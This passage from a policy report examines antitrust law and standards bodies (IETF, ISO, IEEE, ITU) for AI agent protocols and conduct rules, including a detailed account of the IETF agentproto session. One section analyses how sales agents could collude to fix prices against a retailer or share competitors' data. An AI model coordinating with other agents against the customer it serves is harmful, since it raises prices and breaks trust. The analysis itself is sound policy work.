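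Hardin replied that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. This didn't follow, because an installer could place the device higher to allow for the delay. But the reply went out on ASME's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. An internal investigation then cleared everyone. James's role came out only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Before the trial, Hydrolevel kept its lawsuit but sold everything else for salvage value.

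The court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. Five of the six justices held that ASME was liable whether or not it had approved the scheme or gained from it. They reasoned that outsiders had good reason to think Hardin spoke for ASME, and that only ASME could supervise everyone who answered questions in its name. The dissenters objected that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer now exposed a non-profit to crippling damages. The majority stressed that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with a reasonable basis in health or safety.

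The Agentic AI Foundation could face a similar claim. Suppose an A2A maintainer who works for one developer announces that a competitor's agents don't comply with the protocol, and the developer's salespeople pass this on to customers. The foundation could be liable even if nobody else there knew of the plan. It could lower the risk by having a maintainer from another company check each such announcement.

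The second case concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt into law. The code allowed steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, and in 1980 a maker of plastic conduit asked the association to allow plastic too. A professional panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel producers packed the meeting with new members whose only function was to vote against plastic. There were 230 of them, according to Quimbee, a website of legal case summaries. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

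Allied Tube, the largest steel producer involved, argued that it had only lobbied. Under the Noerr doctrine, companies may jointly ask a government for a law that hurts their competitors. Allied Tube said that influencing the association was the same thing, since governments routinely copied the code. The court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. It also held that fully complying with the association's rules was no defence when those rules did too little to stop interested members from biasing the outcome.

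### The European test

In the European Union, Article 101 of the main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. The European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines of 2023 explain how this applies to standards. An agreement on a standard will generally be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- All competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard.
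- The procedure is transparent, so that outsiders can follow the work at each stage.
- Nobody has a duty to comply with the standard.
- Anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which may include paying for patents.

An agreement that doesn't meet every condition isn't automatically illegal, but its members must work out for themselves whether it restricts competition and, if so, whether the exemption applies. The Commission also accepts that a small group may need to start alone to make quick progress, as long as all competitors can join in at major milestones. This allowance would help the four companies behind the Interoperable Context letter.

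The third condition is a problem for conduct standards, because a rule against cheating does little unless signatories have to obey it. The Commission says that making a standard binding on a whole industry is "in principle not indispensable", so agreements that do this will usually not qualify for the exemption. Companies could still voluntarily sign up to enforceable rules, especially if they remained free to use other agents under other rules.

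### Four clauses for the late delivery

Suppose the leading developers, several water suppliers and a few supermarket chains draft common terms for cases like the delayed bottled water. One clause says that all agents will use A2A messages. This is the safest of the four clauses under both laws, provided that anyone can implement the format and every signatory may also use others. It becomes legally risky if someone writes the specification to exclude a rival's product without good reason. The Commission gives an almost identical example, in which a safety standard shuts out a new product that works just as well.

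Another clause forbids agents to lie about stock and delivery dates. American courts would very probably apply the rule of reason, and the defendants could point out that true information helps buyers choose better suppliers. The clause should still let agents refuse to answer, because a duty to disclose stock to competing suppliers would let those suppliers see when a rival had run out and raise their prices.

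A third clause forbids agents to undercut a supplier that has already won an order. Suppose another supplier's agent offers the retailer 2,000 cases for Monday at 10% less. Accepting would get the retailer its water in time for the promotion and save it money, but the clause would block the offer to protect the late supplier. Even if its drafters presented the clause as a rule of good faith, American courts would probably condemn it outright, as they would other agreements not to compete on price. A European authority would treat it as a restriction "by object", the closest European equivalent.

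Even a fixed charge for late delivery, like the one in the previous section's contract, could raise antitrust concerns. The Commission warns that standard terms which directly influence the prices customers pay generally restrict competition by object, and a late-delivery charge works much like a discount. Having each supplier publish its own charge would be safer, since suppliers could then compete by offering customers higher compensation for delays.

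The fourth clause, a refusal to deal with uncertified agents, is the hardest to judge. It would give developers a strong reason to follow the conduct rules, but it is also a boycott. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association refused to approve its burner after tests influenced by its competitors, and that the association's gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court treated the alleged boycott as illegal per se. It has since reserved that treatment mainly for groups that have market power or control something their rivals need, but the leading AI developers could well be such a group.

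The Commission says that pressing outsiders not to sell products that don't comply with a standard can restrict competition by object. In a Dutch crane-hire case, where certified firms could not subcontract work to uncertified ones, the Commission accepted that such a ban may be lawful if certification is completely open, independent and transparent, and recognises equivalent guarantees from other systems. A similar clause for AI agents should meet all of those conditions, so that a bottling company with an open-weight model could get a certificate from any competent auditor.

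A single supermarket chain can usually decide on its own to deal only with certified agents, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Laws against the abuse of market power may still limit a dominant chain.

### When agents cooperate against the customer

Suppose the players in the disclosure game are two competing water suppliers, and "cheating" means cutting the price. The payoffs can stay the same. Each supplier gains by undercutting the other, but both do better when neither cuts its price than when both do. When the suppliers cooperate, however, the retailer pays more. Developers who trained agents to cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma would therefore teach them to fix prices, so a conduct standard has to specify whom an agent should cooperate with.

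Commitments make the problem worse. Two suppliers could use Tennenholtz's design to run identical programs that charge $10 a case as long as the programs' texts match and $6 otherwise. Companies that knowingly adopted such programs would probably have made an illegal agreement, even if their employees had never spoken to each other. The legal case against them would be weaker if each agent learned separately that its price cuts provoke rivals to cut theirs, and stopped making them, because American courts do not generally treat parallel behaviour as an agreement without further evidence of one.

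Companies can also collude through a shared software supplier. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which the software used to help them align their rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage, which admitted no wrongdoing, would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and would train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old.

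Some states have gone further. A New York law in force since December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates rents, even if the software uses only public data. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. A common pricing algorithm is one that two or more companies use and that draws on competitors' data. The law also covers commercial terms other than price, including availability and output.

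A developer that supplies sales agents to several water companies could be in RealPage's position. If its model learned from one supplier's private negotiations and used what it learned to advise a competitor, each supplier might be able to charge higher prices without contacting the others. The developer should keep each customer's data separate. A conduct standard could require this, and competition authorities would have little reason to object.

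### Do AI developers need an exemption to cooperate on safety?

Some proposals would have developers agree to slow their work, which raises a much larger legal problem than a rule about honest agents. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a slower pace. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one.

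Four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down, and Stan writes that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A court would have to find that the companies made an agreement, since several chief executives can support the same idea without making one. The users say they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Noerr doctrine would probably protect such requests anyway.

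Felstead argues that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A developer that pauses by itself takes little legal risk, because it has made no agreement. If several developers promise one another to stop, a court might treat the promise as a plain limit on output and condemn it per se. As a middle course, each developer could sign a separate contract with a common auditor, who tests the models and orders pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

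The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would create an antitrust exemption. Companies could share information about certain severe AI risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the loss of human control. They could also agree to delay a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety, and the government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks. The bill would not protect a conduct standard for ordinary trade, such as a rule against a supplier's agent lying about bottled water.

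Supporters of the bill say that legal doubt already prevents useful work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, cites testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation, even though they were unsure what the law allowed. Legal doubt seems to have limited their cooperation without preventing it.

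US antitrust authorities have offered little reassurance so far. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, and groups such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged them to create a safe harbour for AI safety work. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its article that summer. Companies can ask either agency to review a plan in advance, but the answer often takes months.

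There is a precedent for faster action. In 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Twenty months later, Congress turned this into a statutory exemption that also protected companies from private lawsuits.

Critics of an antitrust exemption think the industry exaggerates its legal risk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing AI development. A joint slowdown could protect a leading company from its challengers.

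Antitrust specialists also seem to see little need for a new law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected their views on agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, and several thought that courts could already tell real safety work from a cartel. One suggested that a standards organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Many still wanted guidance from the agencies. The poll is only a rough guide to expert opinion, because the Chamber, a business lobby, did not publish the contributors' names or a count of their answers.

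The critics are more convincing about standards than about pauses. A promise by competitors to stop releasing products looks enough like a limit on output that a cautious lawyer would have good reason to advise against it. A standard that bans lying takes nothing away from customers, and its drafters can leave out prices and keep certification open. Developers could submit the text to the Justice Department for review before adopting it. The review could take several months, which would be a serious problem in a security emergency but is acceptable for a standard that companies expect to use for years.

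## How well do open internet processes work for agent standards?

Antitrust law favours standards developed through open procedures, and few bodies are as open as the IETF. Anyone can write a proposal there, object to someone else's or appeal against a decision, and nobody has to adopt the result. By July 2026, its participants had spent a year discussing protocols for AI agents. Most wanted the IETF to do the work, but they rejected the proposed scope, which left out how agents behave.

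### From a draft to a standard

A proposal begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can upload and which expires after about six months unless updated. If no existing group covers the subject, supporters can ask for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session at one of the IETF's three meetings a year. IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes these sessions as initial discussions and recommends applying well in advance. Supporters who miss one meeting have to wait about four months for the next.

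Some BoFs are held only to exchange information, and others to test whether there is enough support for a working group. A working group needs a charter, a short text that states what the group will produce and what is outside its scope. The area directors, who manage the IETF's work and together form its steering group, approve or reject the charter after public comment.

The working group then adopts a draft and revises it by email and at meetings until the chairs judge that it has reached rough consensus. The chairs weigh objections instead of counting them, so one engineer who shows that a protocol would leak passwords can hold up a draft that a hundred people like. An objection that the group has already answered doesn't block a draft, however many people repeat it. An area director reviews the text, the whole IETF gets at least two weeks to comment, and the steering group can hold it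 back until the authors fix any serious problem. Editors then publish it in the RFC series, which contains most of the internet's protocols. An RFC can later become a full Internet Standard if at least two independent implementations work together and are in wide use.

An employee of the bottling company could join a working group's mailing list today without paying, and the chairs would have to address any sound objection she raised. In MCP, she would need three months of contributions and a nomination before she could block anything.

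Publishing a standard doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The IETF first published IPv6, its replacement for the internet's addressing system, in 1995, and three decades later only about half of Google's users connected with it.

### The road to Vienna

The IETF's work on agents began with informal side meetings in Madrid in July 2025 and Montreal that November. In January 2026 Raggett told a W3C mailing list that the organisers were preparing a working group and expected it to use existing protocols such as A2A.

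On 18 March, participants held a coordination session in Shenzhen. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, the session was meant to survey work on agents inside and outside the IETF, not to form a group. The IETF's agenda set aside half an hour for questions such as which topics belonged in the IETF. Jennings (2026), in *AI Protocols*, suggested four topics: calling services, sessions between agents, human approval, and access tokens with limited powers. He said the proponents expected to be ready for a group-forming session in July.

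*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) made the formal request in May, and the IETF approved it in June. Three of the nine proponents work for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, China Mobile and Nokia. The ninth, Jonathan Rosenberg, helped design the protocol that sets up most internet phone calls. None of these companies started MCP or A2A, and several sell or run networks.

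At the session in Vienna on 23 July, the proponents wanted a new protocol, running underneath MCP and A2A, to manage long conversations between agents. Their example was a business trip in which the traveller cancels the hotel but keeps the flight. In the late delivery, the two agents might be talking by voice while the supplier's agent sends a long stock file. If the retailer's agent cancels Friday's shipment, the cancellation should arrive without waiting for the file, reach the haulier's agent too, and leave Thursday's shipment alone. The proponents argued that the web's existing protocols can't do all this, and that MCP, A2A and AGNTCY each handle conversations in their own way.

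### How did the room vote?

The chairs ended the session with eight shows of hands. The results appear in IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that one of the chairs used an AI agent to compile from the note-takers' records, the chat and the slides.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
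| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a working group, and about the same share thought its scope was wrong. These answers are compatible because the question on the slide was about a group with a charter "based on" the draft, which leaves room to rewrite the draft. One proponent also warned against reading "not correct" as "not complete", since some participants wanted to add topics and others wanted to remove them.

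The last two rows should worry the proponents more, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything. The gap is partly due to the chairs adding the last question during the session, when far fewer people answered. A protocol also doesn't need 42 implementers. HTML needs support from only two, but they have to be companies whose browsers people use. We can't tell from a show of hands whether the 42 included anyone who could put the protocol into a widely used agent.

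### The objections

Many participants thought the work overlapped with MCP and A2A. One asked why developers who already manage conversations at scale with those protocols would rebuild on a new one. Another pointed out that A2A already gives related tasks a shared identifier. MCP's July version, released five days after the discussion, went in the opposite direction by dropping protocol-level sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation considers this change most important for services that run on many servers at once.

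Rosenberg replied that MCP's difficulty with sessions showed why a new protocol was needed. Part of the disagreement was over the word "session", which MCP's developers use in a narrower sense. Ted Hardie, another participant, suggested describing the work as a way to pass context between parties, so that MCP and A2A developers wouldn't think it was meant to replace their protocols, and Rosenberg liked the idea. Someone from MCP had also proposed changes to the charter, which a proponent from Alibaba took as a sign that MCP's developers were willing to cooperate.

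Several other speakers found the term "agent" unclear or asked for a definition before any discussion of problems. The draft charter describes an agent as an "autonomous, adaptive intelligent software system" that uses AI models to complete a task, and proponents said separate drafts would deal with the definition. Brian Trammell, who favoured a smaller project, said that agents are just programs communicating with each other, and that what is new is how quickly their connections change.

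The definition of an agent matters less for a message format than the argument suggests. If the bottling company's sales program is ten years old and contains no AI model, it can still send a well-formed message that the retailer's agent can process. A conduct standard would need a clearer definition, because somebody would have to decide whether the old program's owner must obey it.

Some participants doubted that parts of the plan were feasible. Besides the session protocol, the proponents wanted a "framework" document explaining how protocols for identity, permission and transport fit together. One speaker wanted to drop the framework because passing permissions along a chain of agents is very complicated and nobody had yet demonstrated a safe way to do it. He preferred to wait for others to build something and then fill the gaps. Waiting is a reasonable way to avoid a bad standard, but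 it lets the consortia act first.

### Why did the charter leave out behaviour?

The draft charter, reproduced in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), puts "standardization of agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics" out of scope. It also excludes "behavioral security", such as stopping a model from hallucinating.

In Vienna, Altanai Bisht objected to such a blanket exclusion. She didn't expect a protocol to solve deepfakes, but thought it should carry signals that help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. Asked a related question, Krishnan said the OAuth group should handle agents' permissions. OAuth is the IETF's system for granting one program access to another.

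The exclusion makes sense because protocol engineers can test whether a cancellation overtakes a file, but not whether a supplier's agent told the truth about its stock. The charter does, however, allow protocols to request confirmation from a person. The supplier's agent could then have to get a manager's approval before it offers 5% off. This would limit the damage from a mistaken offer, but it wouldn't stop a manager from approving a lie.

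Another IETF group, AI Preferences, shows how far the organisation will go towards rules of conduct. It is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI developers may train models on their work. Flanagan explains that the group doesn't try to enforce those preferences or find out whether anyone respects them. In the terms of the disclosure game, it defines what counts as cheating and leaves detection and penalties to others. A separate group, Web Bot Auth, lets a website check cryptographically which automated program is visiting. Both groups have narrow tasks, which probably made them easier to charter than a general project on agents.

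### Did the IETF create the group?

The Vienna session did not create a working group. The area director promised a new mailing list and encouraged people to keep improving the charter, and the chairs planned to confirm the results by email. A week later, *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the IETF had chartered the group "with strong consensus", but it mistook a show of hands for the steering group's approval.

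It is unclear whether the steering group has approved a charter since then. The agenda for a November IETF session lists agentproto, the proposed group's short name, as related work alongside established working groups, which would fit either a new group or a proposal still under discussion. No agreed scope has replaced the one that attendees rejected. Sixteen months after the Madrid side meeting, the IETF had no finished protocol for conversations between agents, while A2A went from launch to version 1.0 in eleven months.

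### Discovery, collaboration and auditing

The Vienna meeting divided agent work among several sessions. One, DAWN (Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities), dealt with how agents find each other. If the bottled-water supplier cannot deliver by Monday, the retailer's agent needs a way to find another supplier's agent, including one it has never dealt with. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares methods under development at the IETF, the Agentic AI Foundation, the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP and open-source projects, and looks for gaps and conflicts between them.

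DAWN's supporters had also hoped to form a working group. *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the session reviewed a charter but did not adopt it. By September, *A Framework for Agent Discovery in DAWN* (Zhang, 2026) called DAWN a working group. This may mean that DAWN has moved faster than agentproto, but it doesn't prove that DAWN has a charter, because anyone can write that in an Internet-Draft.

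A session on Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC) covered how agents from several companies could work together securely. No working group followed, but the organisers hadn't asked for one.

In November, a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting took up auditing, the subject closest to a conduct standard. The session was called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. Its agenda included a talk on the difference between logging and auditing, and use cases from consumers and from businesses that let agents set up cloud services. The chairs banned presentations of particular solutions so that participants could first agree on what the problem was.

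A shared audit record could raise *p*, the chance of catching a cheat. If the supplier's agent promised 1,000 cases for Thursday and passed the job to a haulier's agent, the record would show which agent gave which instruction. But someone would also have to know who owned each agent. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out in Vienna that an agent's credentials expire and its sessions end, so they don't identify a lasting owner to hold responsible. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Mirja Kühlewind, who presented the architecture in San Francisco, accepted that auditing needs some kind of identifier but expected other groups to supply it. A registry like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose could provide it.

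Auditing can also expose private information about people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record detailed enough to settle a dispute over that booking would reveal all of this to anyone who could read it. Flanagan notes that a service can check whether an agent has permission to act without learning who gave the permission. The record of the water delivery could likewise include the promise and the identifier of a responsible company, but leave out the retailer's reasons for wanting the water.

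### The W3C's community group

The W3C has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group, which works on how agents find, identify and talk to one another on the web. Anyone can join without paying for W3C membership, but the group's reports are not W3C standards and carry no formal endorsement. To become standards, they would have to be taken up by a W3C working group, with the patent commitments and reviews that full standards require. Even then, companies would have to implement them, as the W3C learned when browser makers took control of HTML.

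### A war of attrition

Economists often explain slow consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Suppose two companies sponsor rival protocols for communication between agents, and the working group can approve only one. The winning sponsor gets a payoff of *W*, and the one that concedes gets *C*, which is smaller but still positive because it can also use the common standard. Both prefer to agree early, because each year of delay reduces the value of a payoff by a fraction *r*, the discount rate.

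A sponsor that waits loses *rC* a year by putting off a payoff it could have now. In return, the other sponsor might concede. If it does so at a rate of *h* a year, waiting brings an expected gain of *h*(*W* − *C*). Neither sponsor would ever concede if waiting were clearly worthwhile, and both would concede at once if it clearly were not. In the balanced case the loss equals the gain:

*h* = *rC* / (*W* − *C*)

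Either sponsor can end the wait, so it ends at a rate of 2*h*, and the expected delay is 1/(2*h*) years.

If the discount rate is 0.1, *C* is 4 and winning is worth 5, then *h* is 0.4 and the expected delay is 1.25 years. If winning is worth 8 instead, *h* falls to 0.1 and the expected delay rises to 5 years. Agreement therefore takes longer when winning is worth more, even though both sides would gain from reaching it sooner.

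The delay also cancels out the whole advantage of winning. Each sponsor could get 4 by conceding on the first day, and in the balanced case a sponsor that waits gets no more than that on average. If the two tossed a coin on the first day instead, each could expect 4.5 when winning is worth 5, and 6 when it is worth 8.

This is a simplification, because real working groups contain more than two sides and can compromise. In 2013 an IETF group failed to choose a video format for calls in web browsers. Google backed VP8, while Cisco and others backed H.264. Late in 2014 the group agreed that browsers would support both, which ended the dispute but required browser makers to build two formats when one would have been enough.

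In the model, sponsors also earn nothing until they agree. In practice, developers can already use MCP and A2A, and any income from these protocols makes a common standard less urgent for their sponsors. If each sponsor earns 0.2 a year from its existing protocol during the wait, its net loss from waiting falls from 0.4 to 0.2 a year. With *W* at 5, the expected delay then doubles to 2.5 years.

### Is delay ever worth it?

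*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012) analyzes a war of attrition in which each sponsor knows the quality of its own proposal but the others don't. The sponsor of a better proposal has more reason to hold out, so waiting tends to select the better technology. Choosing by coin toss is faster but ignores quality. In their model, either method can be better for society, depending on how much quality varies and how much the sponsors care about winning.

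They also find that a neutral party can improve on both methods by breaking a deadlock, even if it cannot tell which proposal is better. The sponsors get a limited time to reveal which of them is more confident. The IETF has considered something similar. In 2004 Hardie, who later spoke in Vienna, published experimental procedures for deadlocked groups, which included an outside review team and a random choice between the proposals.

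Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested the link between commercial stakes and delay at the IETF. The IETF took increasingly long to produce standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a mainly academic network into a commercial one. To account for heavier workloads and more complicated technology, Simcoe compared standards, which companies have reason to fight over, with the IETF's informational and experimental papers, which nobody has to follow to be compatible. If participants were just busier, both should have slowed down. He found that standards slowed down relative to the other papers as commercial participation grew, and concluded that conflict over who would benefit explained much of the delay.

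The comparison is good evidence that commercial rivalry slows consensus, though the data are more than twenty years old and come from one organisation. It applies only partly to the agent work, because participants in Vienna disagreed more about what problem they were solving than about whose protocol should win. A war of attrition would be more likely later, if the IETF had to pick one company's design for conversations between agents.

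Trammell's suggestion in Vienna would make such a war less likely. He wanted the IETF to standardise only the smallest set of parts that agents need, such as the exact meaning of an identifier that links related messages. A2A and other protocols could then adopt those parts, and each company would keep its own protocol and change a few fields. In the model, this reduces the difference between *W* and *C*, because a company whose wording isn't chosen has little to rebuild.

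## What can ISO, IEEE and the ITU offer?

Members of ISO, IEC, IEEE and the ITU formally approve or reject each proposed standard, and the resulting standards carry weight in trade law, public purchasing and the courts. Standards made this way suit rules of conduct, which should stay the same for years, better than message formats, which change every few months. But most of these bodies' work on agents so far concerns formats, terminology and testing.

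### Who votes?

At ISO and IEC, each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as that of the United States. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the committee on information technology that oversees the AI committee SC 42, lists 25 voting members, including China, India, Nigeria, Russia and the United States.

Under the rules that took effect in October (ISO/IEC 2026), the bottling company's employee would need her national body to appoint her to a working group as an expert, whereas at the IETF she could just join a mailing list. A group can invite her as a guest, but only to two meetings. She can also comment on a draft from home because, according to ISO, national bodies collect comments from interested people before they vote.

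Galpin (2026), an officer of the IEEE Computer Society, distinguishes two kinds of IEEE project, individual and entity-based. In entity-based projects, each company, university or agency that has paid to join has one vote, whatever its size or industry. In individual projects, engineers vote on their own behalf, so a large developer could enrol dozens of its employees in a ballot, much as the steel producers did before the vote on plastic conduit. IEEE limits this by requiring a balance of interests among the voters.

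The ITU has 194 member states. Companies can pay to join its standards arm, ITU-T, where they propose and write much of the text. If a text has regulatory or policy implications, only the states decide whether to approve it.

### How long does approval take?

An ISO or IEC standard normally passes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time for votes, comments or publication | What it takes to continue |
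|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees | Two-thirds in favour, and experts from at least four or five countries |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | None fixed | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Member countries comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of committee members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
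| Approval | They vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same as for enquiry |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | No vote |

The votes and comment periods add up to at least 34 weeks, and drafting and answering comments take up most of the remaining time. ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a standard can get one extension of up to a year. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) backed a nine-month delay to a standard classifying AI systems, moving publication to April 2027, despite an objection from the United Kingdom.

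The limit on negative votes is often stricter than the two-thirds rule. If 25 committee members vote on a draft and nobody else does, 17 votes in favour make two-thirds, but any seven countries could block the draft because their votes would be 28% of the total. Negative votes count only if they come with technical reasons. This discourages openly political vetoes, though a determined government can usually find a technical reason.

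An IEEE project starts when its Standards Board authorises it, and normally has up to four years. A working group writes the draft and a separate ballot group votes on it. At least 75% of the ballot group must respond, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. The working group then sends changes and unresolved objections back to the voters, who can change their votes.

ITU-T approves its standards, which it calls Recommendations, by a quick route or a slow one. On the quick route, a study group consents to a text, which becomes a Recommendation if nobody makes a substantive objection within four weeks. The slow route is for texts with regulatory implications. The ITU consults governments for at least three months, 70% of those replying must agree to consider the text, and a single state can then block it at the meeting. The ITU reports that at one meeting, Study Group 13,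 which works on future networks, consented to 20 new Recommendations on the quick route and approved four on the slow one. The group dropped another that failed to win approval.

### Shortcuts

If a subject is still developing, an ISO or IEC committee can publish a Technical Specification instead of a full standard. This skips the enquiry stage and needs two-thirds support in an eight-week ballot. For an urgent need, a Publicly Available Specification requires only a simple majority, but it expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Committees may publish competing specifications of either type, so these faster routes can also increase fragmentation.

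ISO and IEC can also adopt a text that someone else has written. *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) describes a single adoption process that replaces two older ones. Microsoft's OOXML document format went through one of those, the fast track, where the vote was bitterly contested. The Linux Foundation used the other for SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021.

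A2A could follow. Its foundation would first apply for recognition as a submitter, subject to an eight-week ballot. The committee would then vote for four weeks on whether to consider A2A, and national bodies would vote for twelve weeks on the text. The three votes would take 24 weeks in total, and each would need a two-thirds majority. If the comments showed that the text needed immediate changes, the adoption would end or A2A would enter the ordinary process.

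The foundation would have to go through adoption again for each new version it wanted ISO and IEC to publish. MCP can change in under four months, so an ISO edition would usually be out of date, just as the W3C's endorsements lag behind HTML.

### What are they doing on agents?

SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up in 2017, is best known for standards on terminology and management. Its vocabulary includes a definition of an AI agent. It has also been working on a standard for logging events in AI systems, which could help establish what an agent promised. The published highlights of its parent committee's May 2026 meeting cover the metaverse, brain-inspired computers and 3D printing, but mention no work on agents. SC 42 can start projects that don't appear in such highlights, but agents do not seem to have been a priority for the parent committee.

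The title closest to a conduct standard is "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness", a proposal from ISO's blockchain committee that entered its ballot in August (ISO, 2026). The title does not make clear whether these agents are AI systems.

IEEE is more active. FIPA, which tried to make sincerity part of its standard for agents, joined it in 2005. Of IEEE's new projects, P3931 is the most like A2A. It covers how agents describe themselves, find one another and appear in registries. Its scope includes methods for detecting misleading or malicious descriptions (IEEE, 2026), so a supplier's agent that advertised a skill it lacked might break the standard. But the scope excludes identity frameworks, trust scoring and governance policies, which the retailer would need to decide whether to believe a stock report.

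Several other IEEE projects serve particular settings. IEEE (2026) covers the architecture of industrial agents and has a companion project on how they work together. A separate project, IEEE (2026), covers specifying, buying and testing them for factories. IEEE's *Standard for Interoperability Specification for Scientific Intelligent Agent Systems* (2026) also covers laboratory equipment. IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) is more general and concerns commercial use. IEEE (2025) is developing benchmarks that may measure an agent's "ethical compliance" but will not prescribe how agents deal with one another. An older project covers interfaces for language-model agents, and Padget (2025) said it had been running for about a year by March 2025.

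The ITU approaches agents from the perspective of telecommunications. Its *Requirements and framework of AI agent communication network in IMT-2020 networks* covers how agents exchange information and share tasks over 5G and later networks. It is due in June 2028, when A2A will be more than three years old. *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* aims to define common terms, because the ITU's own projects use inconsistent ones. Other ITU study groups have started work on *Requirements and Framework for AI Agent Collaboration for Foundation Models* (2025) and on agents in connected devices (*LS/i on the initiation of a new work item*, 2026).

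In July the ITU also announced a focus group on trust and identity. According to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026), it will examine how people and agents can authenticate one another and how agents' actions can remain accountable. Compare the Cloud's *UN standards body opens a working group* adds that the group is open to lawyers and regulators as well as engineers, and planned to hold its first meeting in Paris in November. A focus group only does preparatory work, so any Recommendation would come later from a study group.

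| Project | Stage | Sponsor or backers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
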